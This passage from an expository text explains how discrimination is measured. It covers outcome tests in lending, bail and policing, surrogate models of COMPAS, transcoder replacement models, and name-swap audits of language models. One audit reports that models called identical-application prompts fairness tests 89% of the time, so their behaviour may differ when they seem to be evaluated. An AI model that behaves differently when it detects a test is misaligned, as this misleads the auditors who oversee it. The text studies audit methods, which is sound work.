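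Arnold and colleagues use the broader meaning of racial bias, which includes treating drug charges more harshly if Black defendants face them more often. They also reweighted their data so that Black defendants matched white defendants on recorded characteristics, such as the type of charge, and the gap hardly changed. Differences in these characteristics therefore explain little of the gap, though unrecorded differences could still explain it.

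### Requiring two tests to agree

Few institutions assign decision-makers at random, but Gaebler and Goel's combined test needs only the decision rate and the success rate for each group. In lending, it finds discrimination against a group if that group's members both get loans less often and repay them more often. If only one of these is true, the result is inconclusive.

Let R be the bank's best estimate of an applicant's chance of repaying. The test requires that, as R rises, the share of applicants at each R who belong to group 1 either never falls or never rises. This condition on the risk distributions is equivalent to the monotone likelihood ratio property. It usually holds if the bank finds it about equally hard to judge applicants from either group.

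The proof shows that if the bank's threshold for group 1 is no higher than its threshold for group 0, the two tests can't both indicate discrimination against group 1.

- If group 1 is the more creditworthy group overall, the condition guarantees that at least as large a share of group 1 as of group 0 lies above any given threshold. A lower threshold for group 1 can only add to its loans. Its lending rate therefore can't be below group 0's.
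- If group 0 is the more creditworthy group, the condition guarantees that its members above any given threshold repay at least as often as group 1's members above the same threshold. A lower threshold for group 1 can only add riskier borrowers. Its repayment rate therefore can't be above group 0's.

So if group 1 has both a lower lending rate and a higher repayment rate, its threshold must be higher. The researcher doesn't need to know which group is more creditworthy, because one of the two tests is right either way.

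Without the condition, the two tests can agree and both be wrong. In Gaebler and Goel's counterexample, a bank lends to everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. It lends to 50% of red applicants and 38% of blue applicants. Among borrowers, 62% of the red group and 67% of the blue group repay. Blue applicants' chances of repaying are more spread out than red applicants', so the combined test finds discrimination against the blue group although there is none.

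In the first situation with the red and blue drivers, the condition holds because blue drivers make up a steadily larger share of drivers as the chance of contraband rises. In the second, it fails because blue drivers are over-represented among both the least and the most suspicious drivers. The combined test gives the same answer in both, and a researcher can't tell from search rates and hit rates alone which situation applies.

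Gaebler and Goel therefore checked whether the condition held in estimated risk distributions for online loan applicants, law students taking the bar exam, defendants awaiting trial, and people stopped by the police. It held approximately in all four. They then simulated decisions using these distributions and many different thresholds. The combined test was nearly always right when it reached a conclusion, while the ordinary outcome test often identified the favoured group as the one discriminated against. These checks are reassuring but not conclusive, because the risk estimates used only recorded information, and the loan estimates used repayment data only from people who had received loans.

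They then applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California law enforcement agencies in 2022. It indicated that 33 agencies searched Black people on weaker evidence than white people, and that 32 searched Hispanic people on weaker evidence than white people. Nearly all the other results were inconclusive, which is not evidence that those agencies applied equal standards. The ordinary outcome test suggests that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people. Gaebler and Goel doubt this because it conflicts with a large body of earlier research.

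### When the score and the cutoff are visible

The threshold test, the comparison of judges and the combined test all try to learn about a threshold that nobody can observe. A network's score and cutoff are on file. Hull shows that if a decision depends only on whether a score passes a cutoff t, the marginal outcome test becomes a direct comparison:

gap = (average outcome in group 0 at score t) − (average outcome in group 1 at score t)

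Computer scientists call a score calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome in every group. For a network, the marginal outcome test checks calibration at a single score. It requires neither random assignment nor a model of the risk distribution.

The bank doesn't need to know how refused applicants would have repaid either. If repayment changes smoothly with the score, applicants just above the cutoff provide enough information. But few people score exactly t, so a researcher has to include everyone within some distance of it. A wide band reintroduces infra-marginality, but there may be too few people in a narrow one. In the lending network with tightly clustered incomes, practically nobody in group 0 is near the cutoff, so the groups can't be compared there. And if employees sometimes overrule the network, the decision no longer depends only on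 the score, and the threshold is partly hidden again.

The best-known comparison of this kind is Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues' *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), which studied a commercial algorithm that health systems use to choose patients for extra help with complex needs. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the program automatically identified patients with scores in the 97th percentile or above and referred those between the 55th and 96th percentiles to their doctors for a decision. Among patients with scores in the 97th percentile, Black patients had on average 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients, which means a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same help.

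The algorithm did not receive patients' race. The gap arose from the label, the quantity the developers trained the algorithm to predict. They wanted to find sick patients but used future health care costs as the label. The health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients because Black patients have less access to care. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that Black patients' costs were about the same as those of healthier white patients. An outcome test based on cost could therefore have missed the large gap that a test based on illness found.

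Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect on enrolment by simulation. They replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients from below it until the marginal patients of both races were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those receiving extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

An outcome test is reliable only if the outcome is measured well, which is also a problem for the bail study. If police are more likely to rearrest a Black defendant than a white defendant who commits the same new crime, rearrests exaggerate how dangerous Black defendants are. Arnold and colleagues point out that their estimate would then understate the bias. Researchers auditing a network should ask what its label measures before they compare outcomes, because a network can predict a flawed label equally well for every group.

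### Passing while using race, and failing while ignoring it

Even with the right outcome, an outcome test checks whether groups are held to different standards, not whether the network uses group membership. The lending network can show how either can happen without the other. Suppose that the chance of repayment is 0.7 + 0.2Z in group 0 and 0.6 + 0.2Z in group 1, within the limits of 0 and 1. Since Z is on average 0.5 higher in group 1, the two groups have the same risk distribution, and Z understates how creditworthy group 0 is.

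One bank uses the original network, which never receives G and approves anyone with Z above 0.5. A second bank's network receives G, calculates the true chance of repayment, and approves anyone whose chance is at least 75%. Incomes are widely spread in both cases.

| | Network that ignores G | Network that uses G |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff in Z, group 0 and group 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.75 |
| Approval rates | 31% and 50% | 40% and 40% |
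| Repayment at the cutoff | 80% and 70% | 75% and 75% |
| Average repayment among borrowers | 91% and 85% | 88% and 88% |
| Share of applicants whose decision depends on G | None | About 19% |

The network that ignores G fails the marginal outcome test because group 0 applicants must be safer borrowers to get a loan. It also fails the combined test, which is the correct result because the bank does require a higher chance of repayment from group 0. The network that uses G passes every test in this section, even though changing the recorded group would change its decision for about one applicant in five. So neither passing nor failing an outcome test proves whether a network uses race.

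This happens with other numbers too. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues, 2019) measures how far a classifier departs from a single standard by the share of people whose decision would change if one cutoff applied to their true chance of the outcome. That share is about 10% for the network that ignores G, measured against the second bank's 75% standard. The paper proves that high accuracy guarantees a small departure, up to a margin that depends on the data and not on the classifier. If group membership improves predictions, using it can bring a network closer to passing. Measuring the departure requires objective outcomes for a representative sample of people, not just for borrowers.

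Economists call the second bank's practice accurate statistical discrimination, which means using group membership to make correct predictions about individuals. It can still be unlawful. For example, American police may not use race to decide whom to search except in narrow circumstances, such as when the description of a particular suspect includes it.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, note that outcome tests cannot detect accurate statistical discrimination. They instead compared how often New York City judges released white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, which they inferred from the results of especially lenient judges. Overall, the release rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants. By the most conservative estimate, 4.2 points of that gap remained when comparing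 defendants with the same potential for misconduct. They attribute the remaining gap to both racial bias and statistical discrimination.

This alternative measure doesn't establish the use of race either. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021), the same economists trained an algorithm to recommend release without giving it race, ethnicity or gender. It still recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

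A similar limit affects *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026), a study of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference where reviewers are not supposed to know who wrote a paper. An official called an area chair decides the borderline cases. In the 2019 to 2025 data, borderline papers without an author from a top-25 institution had an acceptance rate 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower than papers with such an author and the same reviewer scores. Under the strictest statistical check, that gap could be due to chance, but a gap of 2.8 points in the 2026 papers passed the same check.

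If area chairs demanded more of these papers, the accepted ones should have done better afterwards than other accepted papers with similar scores, and the rejected ones better than other rejected papers with similar scores. Ibrahim and colleagues compared citations, novelty and other outcomes for both accepted and rejected papers, and found no such pattern for institutional prestige. But the acceptance gap was 3.4 points among papers already posted publicly under their authors' names, and only 0.2 points among the rest. Area chairs may have treated a famous institution as a sign of quality and been roughly right. They would then be using the information that anonymous review is meant to hide, and the outcome test would still show equal standards. Alternatively, well-known institutions may attract citations regardless of quality, which would conceal a stricter standard for everyone else.

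A decision-maker can even pass the test by choosing at random. Hull describes research by Feigenberg and Miller on traffic stops in Texas, where marginal hit rates were equal across racial groups although troopers searched minority drivers more often. Among drivers with similar recorded characteristics, the typical trooper effectively chose whom to search at random. Under random selection, the drivers at the margin are no different from any others, so if two groups carry contraband equally often, their hit rates will match no matter how much more often troopers search one group.

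## Fitting a simpler model to a network's outputs

Outcome tests don't show how a network calculates its scores. A researcher can study the calculation without looking inside the network by fitting a simpler model, called a surrogate, to the scores. But the surrogate may give weight to race even if the network doesn't.

### Fitting a surrogate and measuring its fidelity

A global surrogate imitates the network across a whole population. The researcher records the network's output for many inputs, then chooses the surrogate's parameters to minimise the average squared difference between the two sets of outputs:

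(1/T) × Σ (S(xₜ) − Ŝ(xₜ))²

Here S(xₜ) is the network's score for case t, Ŝ(xₜ) is the surrogate's score for the same case, and T is the number of cases. The surrogate learns to predict the network's scores, not what later happens to the applicants. A regression of a network's scores on race and income is therefore a surrogate, and it is subject to omitted-variable bias, like any other regression.

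A local surrogate imitates the network only for inputs close to one case. The best-known method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the network on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving the closest copies the most weight. For the bank's lending decision, a local surrogate would show that income matters a great deal for an applicant near the cutoff and not at all for one far above it. Both results are correct, but neither describes the bank's rule for all applicants. LIME also requires running the network on new inputs, which an outsider with only a file of past scores can't do.

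Researchers judge a surrogate by its fidelity. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, uses a common formula:

fidelity = 1 − (average squared difference between surrogate and network) / (variance of the network's outputs)

A fidelity of 1 means the surrogate reproduces the network's outputs exactly, and 0 means it does no better than always guessing their average.

A high-fidelity surrogate isn't necessarily accurate at the network's task. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to it with a fidelity of 0.92. The network accounted for 87% of the variation in actual costs, an ordinary linear regression on the costs for 78%, and the surrogate for only 67%. The gap between the two linear models is surprisingly large, because linear models fitted by least squares to the same cases differ only by the part of the network's errors that a linear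 formula could predict. This network may therefore have been making fairly simple mistakes.

A surrogate with a fidelity of 0.92 leaves 8% of the variation in the network's outputs unexplained, and that 8% matters more for claims about use than the variation it explains. When incomes are widely spread, the gap between the groups in the lending network accounts for only 6% of the variation in scores, so the surrogate could miss the group effect completely.

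Even a surrogate with nearly perfect fidelity can be wrong about which inputs the network uses. If the researcher's data lack something that the network responds to, the surrogate will use whatever is correlated with it. If the surrogate has the wrong functional form, such as a straight line where the network has a step, it may use race to reduce the resulting error. Even with every input and a suitable form, other surrogates may fit about as well while giving race a very different weight. Researchers ran into all of these problems when they tried to reconstruct COMPAS.

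### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. It comes from a proprietary formula, not a neural network, and outsiders have had to fit surrogates to the scores because they can't see the formula. Defendants complete a questionnaire that provides 137 items of data. The company that makes COMPAS, equivant (formerly Northpointe), states in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of these items assess defendants' needs and are not used in the risk score.

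In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a logistic regression to the COMPAS scores of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. It had obtained the scores through a public records request. The regression predicted the log-odds that COMPAS rated a defendant medium or high risk instead of low. It controlled for sex, age, number of prior offences, whether the current charge was a misdemeanour, and whether the defendant reoffended within two years.

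The coefficient for Black defendants, compared with white defendants, was 0.477, with a standard error of 0.069. ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score. That figure applies only to a man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and commits no new offence in the next two years. His predicted chance of a higher score in the regression is 17.9% if he is white and 25.9% if he is Black. For an otherwise identical man under 25, the chances are 44.6% and 56.4%, so a Black defendant is only 27% more likely to get a higher score, even though the coefficient is the same.

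*False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a published reply, concluded that ProPublica's statistics were faulty and had failed to show that COMPAS itself was biased. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, objected that ProPublica had divided defendants into three broad age bands, as if age made no difference within a band. The median age in Broward County was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. If the Black defendants in the 25-to-45 band were also younger than the white defendants in it, a surrogate that treated everyone in the band as the same age would attribute some of the effect of age to race.

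Rudin and colleagues tried to recover the true effect of age. Northpointe's documentation gives an equation for the violent-crime version of the score, a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest, and three subscales that combine questionnaire items. Race isn't in the equation. Being younger raises the score, and Rudin and colleagues assumed that the subscales can only add to it. The lowest score at each age should then belong to someone with no criminal history and nothing else that raises the score besides age.

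When plotted against age, these lowest scores formed a bent line, so the effect of age was not linear. For the general version of the score, the line fell by 0.056 raw points a year up to age 33, by 0.033 a year until about 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. (COMPAS later converts raw points to a scale from 1 to 10.) If Black defendants in ProPublica's middle band were three years younger on average than the white defendants, for example, age alone would raise their raw scores by 0.10 to 0.17 points.

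Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from each defendant's score and tried to predict the remainder with several kinds of model, once with race among the inputs and once without it. These are the typical errors for the general score, measured as the root of the average squared error:

| Type of surrogate | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.573 | 0.562 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.533 | 0.524 |
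| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 |

For every surrogate that used race, another did almost as well without it. Rudin and colleagues therefore proposed that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

A small difference in error doesn't always mean a small effect, though. If half the defendants were Black and race were unrelated to the other inputs, a race effect of about 0.2 raw points would reduce the error from 0.533 to 0.524. On the age curve, that is equivalent to a defendant under 33 being three or four years younger. The effect could be larger if the other inputs partly predict race, because a surrogate without race could then use them in its place. So nearly equal errors are good evidence against ProPublica's inference, but weaker evidence that race makes no difference.

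The age curve also depends on assumptions that outsiders can't fully check. It requires that, at most ages, somebody in the data has the lowest possible value on every subscale. But Rudin and colleagues had only 4 of the 26 questionnaire items that make up the general score's subscales, and none of those on work and education or on substance abuse. In an earlier version, *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018), they pointed out that several people of the same age often shared the same lowest score, which would be unlikely if their unrecorded answers were adding different amounts.

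Northpointe's reply supports Rudin and colleagues on age. According to their paper *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), the company called its published equation an informal description and said that the guide was not the place to discuss how it transforms variables. It also objected that Rudin and colleagues had kept age at first arrest in both the models with age and those without, and that they had counted charges, whereas COMPAS counts arrests. When they switched to arrests, they found a somewhat clearer relationship between criminal history and the score. Their surrogate had therefore understated the role of criminal history, at least in part because an input was wrong.

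ProPublica's best-known finding, which doesn't depend on a surrogate, is that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Rudin and colleagues showed that a rule using only age can produce the same kind of gap. If a court predicted rearrest for everyone aged 24 or under and nobody else, the error rate among defendants who weren't rearrested would be about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. Error rates therefore can't establish that a score uses race, and neither can the outcome tests.

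### Checking a surrogate on scores with known inputs

The age bands can't be the whole explanation for ProPublica's result. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, fitted a surrogate to COMPAS in which the effect of age could take almost any shape, and it still gave higher scores to Black defendants and lower scores to white defendants. Their surrogate adds up a separate curve for each input:

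Ŝ = h₀ + h₁(age) + h₂(race) + h₃(number of priors) + …

The researcher can plot each curve and add terms for pairs of inputs that interact. Tan and colleagues also trained a second model of the same form, on the same people, to predict whether those people actually reoffended, and compared its curves with the surrogate's. The curves for the number of prior offences were similar, but the curves for race differed. The surrogate rated Black defendants as riskier, and white defendants as safer, than the model trained on actual outcomes did.

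Tan and colleagues tested their method on two scores whose inputs were known. One was a published rule for estimating whether a pedestrian stopped by New York police has a weapon. It adds 3 points if the officer stopped the person for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. They calculated this score for 126,457 stops and fitted a surrogate using 40 recorded features. The surrogate recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave every other feature a weight of 0. This was an easy test, since the rule is linear and the data contained all its inputs.

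A harder test used a score that Chicago's police department had published for the risk that someone would be involved in a shooting. The department also published data on 16 features and said that the score used only eight of them. Tan and colleagues gave the surrogate all 16. It assigned importance to the eight that the police said they used and none to the other eight, which included race and sex. The second model, trained on actual shootings, did give weight to the unused features. A surrogate can therefore correctly ignore features that the score doesn't use, even when they help predict the outcome.

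In both tests, the surrogate had access to everything the score used. To find out whether this was true of COMPAS, Tan and colleagues devised a test for missing inputs:

1. Fit a surrogate to the scores, and record its error for each person.
2. Fit a second model to the real outcomes using the same inputs, and record its error for each person.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of errors.
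4. If the correlation is clearly above zero, conclude that the data probably lack an input that affects the score and also predicts the outcome.

Suppose a researcher studying the lending network has no record of income. Within each group, applicants with high incomes get higher scores than the surrogate predicts. They also repay more often than the outcome model predicts, so the two models' errors are positively correlated.

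The correlation was zero or very close to it for the New York and Chicago scores and for those of Lending Club, an online lender. For COMPAS, it was between 0.10 and 0.13, which suggests that ProPublica's data lack something important. The surrogates' poor fidelity also suggests this, since linear models, additive models and random forests all had typical errors of at least 2 points on COMPAS's 10-point scale. Adding 3,000 more people to the training data reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, so a shortage of cases was probably not the main problem.

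The test can miss inputs that affect the score but don't predict the outcome. If an employer's score rewarded a diploma unrelated to job performance, as in *Griggs*, leaving the diploma out of the data would reduce the surrogate's accuracy but not the outcome model's, so their errors might not be correlated. Yet this is the kind of input a discrimination lawyer would want to find. A positive correlation isn't conclusive either, since both models may do badly on the same unusual people.

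Rudin and colleagues argue that missing inputs could distort Tan and colleagues' curve for age as well as their curve for race. If young defendants give riskier answers to unrecorded questions about work, the surrogate will exaggerate the effect of youth. The studies' conclusions about race therefore depend on different conditions:

| Study | Result for race | What the conclusion requires |
|---|---|---|
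| ProPublica | Large coefficient | Every relevant input, and no effect of age within the three bands |
| Tan and colleagues | Higher scores for Black defendants | Every relevant input |
| Rudin and colleagues | Almost no gain in accuracy from adding race | A correct age curve, and other inputs that cannot stand in for race |

ProPublica's conditions almost certainly fail, and Tan and colleagues' test suggests that theirs does too. Rudin and colleagues' conditions are plausible, but only the company can confirm them. The published equation has no term for race, but COMPAS may still rely on a proxy for it, such as answers to questions about employment, including how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above minimum wage. Nobody can determine how much such answers matter without access to them.

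### Reporting a range instead of one surrogate

Even with every input available, the choice of which surrogate to report may be arbitrary. For the lending network with tightly clustered incomes, linear surrogates with a fidelity of at least 0.95 can have a coefficient on group membership anywhere from about −0.65 to 0.65, although the correct value is 0. With widely spread incomes, the range is about −0.95 to 0.95, because 5% of a larger variance allows more error. Someone who wants to hide a network's dependence on race can therefore choose a high-fidelity surrogate that gives race little or no weight.

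Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, propose reporting the whole range. They first define how much a single model f relies on a variable. The researcher swaps the variable's values between people at random, so that they no longer say anything about the individual, and measures how much worse the model's predictions become:

model reliance = (average error after swapping) / (average error before swapping)

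A value of 1 means that the model doesn't rely on the variable, and a value of 2 means that its error doubles without it. The researcher then chooses a family of models, a reference model, and a tolerance ε, and considers every model in the family whose average error is at most ε above the reference model's. Statisticians call this collection a Rashomon set, after the film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance in the set:

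[lowest model reliance, highest model reliance], over all models with error ≤ reference error + ε

If the whole range is close to 1, no surrogate that fits well relies on the variable, and if the whole range is well above 1, they all do. If the range includes both values close to 1 and values well above it, the data and the chosen family don't determine whether a surrogate that fits well relies on the variable. A larger tolerance ε widens the range, so the researcher has to justify the choice of ε as well as the family.

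To draw conclusions about the original system, the researcher has to assume that at least one well-fitting surrogate relies on the variable exactly as much as the system does. This assumption is weaker than assuming that the surrogate has the right formula, but it can still fail. A researcher without income data would find that every well-fitting surrogate of the lending network relies on group membership, even though the network never receives that information.

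Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS with a flexible family of surrogates. They asked how much the score relies on race, sex, or proxies for them that the data don't include, so that race and sex could stand in for some of the missing questionnaire answers. They concluded that these are probably not the dominant factors in the score. This fits Rudin and colleagues' results, but the score could still depend on them moderately. The calculation is practical only for some families of model, such as linear ones, and Fisher and colleagues described it as an open problem for neural networks used as surrogates.

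### When a surrogate meets unfamiliar inputs

A surrogate's fidelity depends on the data used to measure it. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict California house prices using only areas in the middle 80% by income, then fitted a linear surrogate to it. In the poorest 10% of areas, fidelity fell from about 0.65 to 0.29. In the richest 10%, fidelity stayed at about 0.65, but the surrogate predicted prices more accurately than the network, although it had been less accurate in the middle range. Someone checking only fidelity would not have noticed that the network had become less reliable in the richest areas.

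In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem when they simplified part of a network instead of fitting a new model to its outputs. They used transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Transformers use attention, which compares two lists of numbers, called queries and keys, to determine how much each position in the text draws on earlier positions.

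The researchers trained small transformers to predict closing brackets in sequences such as "([]){}", with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. To predict the correct one, a network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. They then simplified the queries and keys in the second attention layer, either by keeping only the few dimensions along which they varied most or by sorting them into clusters and replacing each with the centre of its cluster.

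With only four dimensions left, the simplified network matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time on bracket patterns seen in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. When brackets were nested 11 or 12 deep, the original often succeeded where a version with eight dimensions failed. The simplified versions seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and lost finer details that the original needed for unfamiliar cases.

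A simplification can also make a network look better than it is. In another version, each position could draw on only the single earlier position with the highest attention. It matched the original on new patterns but was slightly more accurate on deeply nested brackets, so a researcher relying on it would have overestimated how well the network handles deep nesting.

Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. The simplified versions agreed with the originals more often on Java than on other programming languages. This gap was largest when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. In one case, simplifying a single attention component reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in a language the network was not trained on. More deeply nested Java code produced no clear gap, so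 the problem doesn't appear with every change in the inputs.

These networks were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. Fitting the simplification on more varied data would probably help, but Friedman and colleagues note that it could still discard an important feature, because the network may represent that feature only faintly. Similarly, suppose a lending network considers nationality only for applicants with unusual employment histories. If such applicants are rare in the test data, a surrogate can ignore nationality and still have excellent fidelity.

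### Replacement models built from sparse features

Newer methods replace large parts of a network with components that are easier to interpret. Most of a transformer's computation outside attention happens in blocks called MLPs. A transcoder replaces an MLP and is trained to reproduce its output using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature here is an internal unit of the transcoder, which researchers then try to match to a property of the input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can also directly affect later layers. A network with all its MLPs replaced by transcoders is called a replacement model.

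*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this research, explains how to make a replacement model match the original network exactly on a given prompt. The researcher keeps the original's attention patterns, records the transcoders' error at each layer, and adds it back. The match doesn't show that the transcoders are good, because these corrections would make bad ones match too. The features explain less of the result when more of it comes from the corrections.

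Researchers therefore also test replacement models without corrections. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs in the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell] and compared the results on 512 prompts. The replacement model kept the overall composition, object placement and style, but got textures, small objects and sharp edges wrong. It might be adequate for studying how the generator arranges a scene, but would be a poor basis for claims about small details.

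For language models, *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) measured how often the original and the replacement gave the highest probability to the same next token (a word or part of a word). The smallest replacement model agreed with its original 98.7% of the time. This measure is coarse, because the two models would count as agreeing even if the original gave a token a probability of 99% and the replacement gave it 51%. The study therefore also used KL divergence, which compares the probabilities and is zero only if they are identical.

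Surrogates that closely imitate each layer may not closely imitate the whole network when combined. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compared transcoders with simplified MLPs that keep only some of the network's own neurons active. The transcoders reproduced individual MLPs more accurately than one neuron-based version and less accurately than another. But when transcoders replaced all the MLPs together, the final probabilities diverged from the original network's substantially more than with any neuron-based version. Small errors in one layer can matter a lot if later layers depend on exactly what was lost.

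A replacement model could match every output of a network and still work differently inside. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting algorithms, which can put a list in the same order by different steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy network whose workings the researchers knew. The network calculated its result in several steps, but the transcoder reproduced its behaviour with a sum of one-step shortcuts.

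The demonstration doesn't show how often this happens in large language models, but when it does happen, it would matter for claims about what a network uses. Suppose a network estimates an applicant's nationality from their name and address, then lowers the score for certain nationalities. A replacement model might produce the right scores directly from the name and address, without estimating nationality internally. A researcher who examined the replacement could wrongly conclude that the network doesn't estimate nationality either.

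## Changing the inputs and comparing the outputs

Anyone who can run a network can test it more directly than by fitting a surrogate. They can submit an application, change only the applicant's recorded race, submit it again and compare the scores. People who study human decisions can rarely do this, because an employer who reads the same application twice will notice, whereas a network that stores nothing between requests processes the second version with no record of the first.

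A paired audit repeats this over many cases. Its estimate is the average change in output:

(1/n) × Σ [f(xᵢ, A = 1) − f(xᵢ, A = 0)]

Here f is the network, A is the attribute that the researcher changes, xᵢ is everything else in case i, and n is the number of cases. In the earlier example, S = 2Z − G, a regression on group alone misses the penalty for group 1. In a paired audit, changing the group from 0 to 1 lowers S by exactly 1 for every applicant.

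The design comes from labour economics. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers in Boston and Chicago fictitious résumés with distinctively Black or white names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that the résumés with white names received 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. In a later experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies, the gap was 1.6 points.

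### Three audits of language models

Gao and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 14 language models. They took 6,006 real job postings and created four pairs of candidates for each, with nothing but the name differing within a pair. The models had to answer yes or no to inviting each candidate to a phone interview. Only pairs with two different answers affect the estimate:

gap = (pairs where only the white name gets a yes − pairs where only the Black name does) / all pairs

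GPT-3.5, the oldest model, favoured white names by (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models on job applications, loan applications and emergency patients, again changing only the names. Across 40,726 requests, the models rated single cases from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four cases. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant difference between groups after correction for the number of comparisons. A null result means little if the test couldn't have detected a difference, so they also calculated how large a gap they might have missed. In hiring, any penalty in the rankings is probably smaller than about 0.05 of a position. The ranking test was less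 sensitive for loans and patients.

A third audit found that models estimated higher salaries for men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave each of 2,484 résumés twelve identities, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, estimates for the male versions were on average 1.0% to 2.8% higher than for the female versions.

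### Why results depend on the prompt

Differences between models explain only some of this disagreement. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) cites an earlier audit in which GPT-3.5 and a Llama model preferred women's names when choosing between candidates, but gave women lower salaries. Lukk tested the effect of format using requests for financial aid. The 14 models favoured minority claimants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some groups when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran designed their audit to look for the same reversal and did not find it. When they reran Lukk's requests, the results went in the original directions but were too uncertain to confirm them, so the reversal may depend on something in those requests.

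Details that seem irrelevant to race can also change a model's outputs. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found racial gaps close to zero with short prompts that warned against discrimination. When they added Meta's name, location and a description of its culture, one model's gap rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates, and gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in three leading commercial models. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. The gap also remained when they deleted the diversity-related phrases from Meta's description, so those phrases were not the main cause.

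Where the cutoff falls may explain part of this. Suppose a lending network subtracts 0.2 from the score of everyone in group 1, and incomes are widely spread. With a cutoff of 1, the penalty reduces the group's approval rate from 50% to 46%. With a cutoff of 5, hardly anyone qualifies, and the penalty reduces the rate only from 2.3% to 1.8%. A prompt that makes a model stricter or more lenient can therefore change the gap in decisions even if the model's response to race stays the same. Karvonen and Marks had to use an older Claude model for the selective prompt because the newer one rejected nearly everybody, which leaves little room for a gap.

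A model may also behave differently if the prompt looks like a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four applications that were identical except for the names, and the models ranked them equal every time. The models did the same when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed. When asked what such a request was for, they called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The ties provide no evidence about race, since any four applications with the same content would have tied. Lukk found that racial differences in how models divided $10,000 between claimants averaged $121 when the requests also differed in other ways, but only $36 when nothing except the names differed.

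Some apparent effects of a prompt come from mistakes in the audit. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's checks, new wording seemed to lower the ratings of applications with Black names by 0.32 points. The Black names in that subset happened to be on weaker applications, and the difference shrank to 0.01 when Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications.

### What a new name changes

A language model usually receives a name, not a recorded race, and a name conveys more than race. It can suggest education, income and citizenship, as Keita and colleagues note, and also age, since first names go in and out of fashion. Suppose a score responds to perceived race by β and to perceived social class by γ, and that the new name changes perceived class by δ. The audit then estimates

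β + γδ

The omitted-variable formula applies here too, so a larger audit wouldn't remove the second term. The audit shows that the name affects the score, but attributing the effect to race requires names that suggest the same class, or some other way to separate race from class.

Keita and colleagues used male and female versions that differed in the name, title and pronouns, and also in descriptions such as "decisive" or "empathetic". To separate these two sets of cues, they combined the male name line with the female descriptions, and vice versa, on 300 résumés. Where the name line had a statistically clear effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the salary gap. The descriptions accounted for the rest, and an employer might consider some of them relevant to the job.

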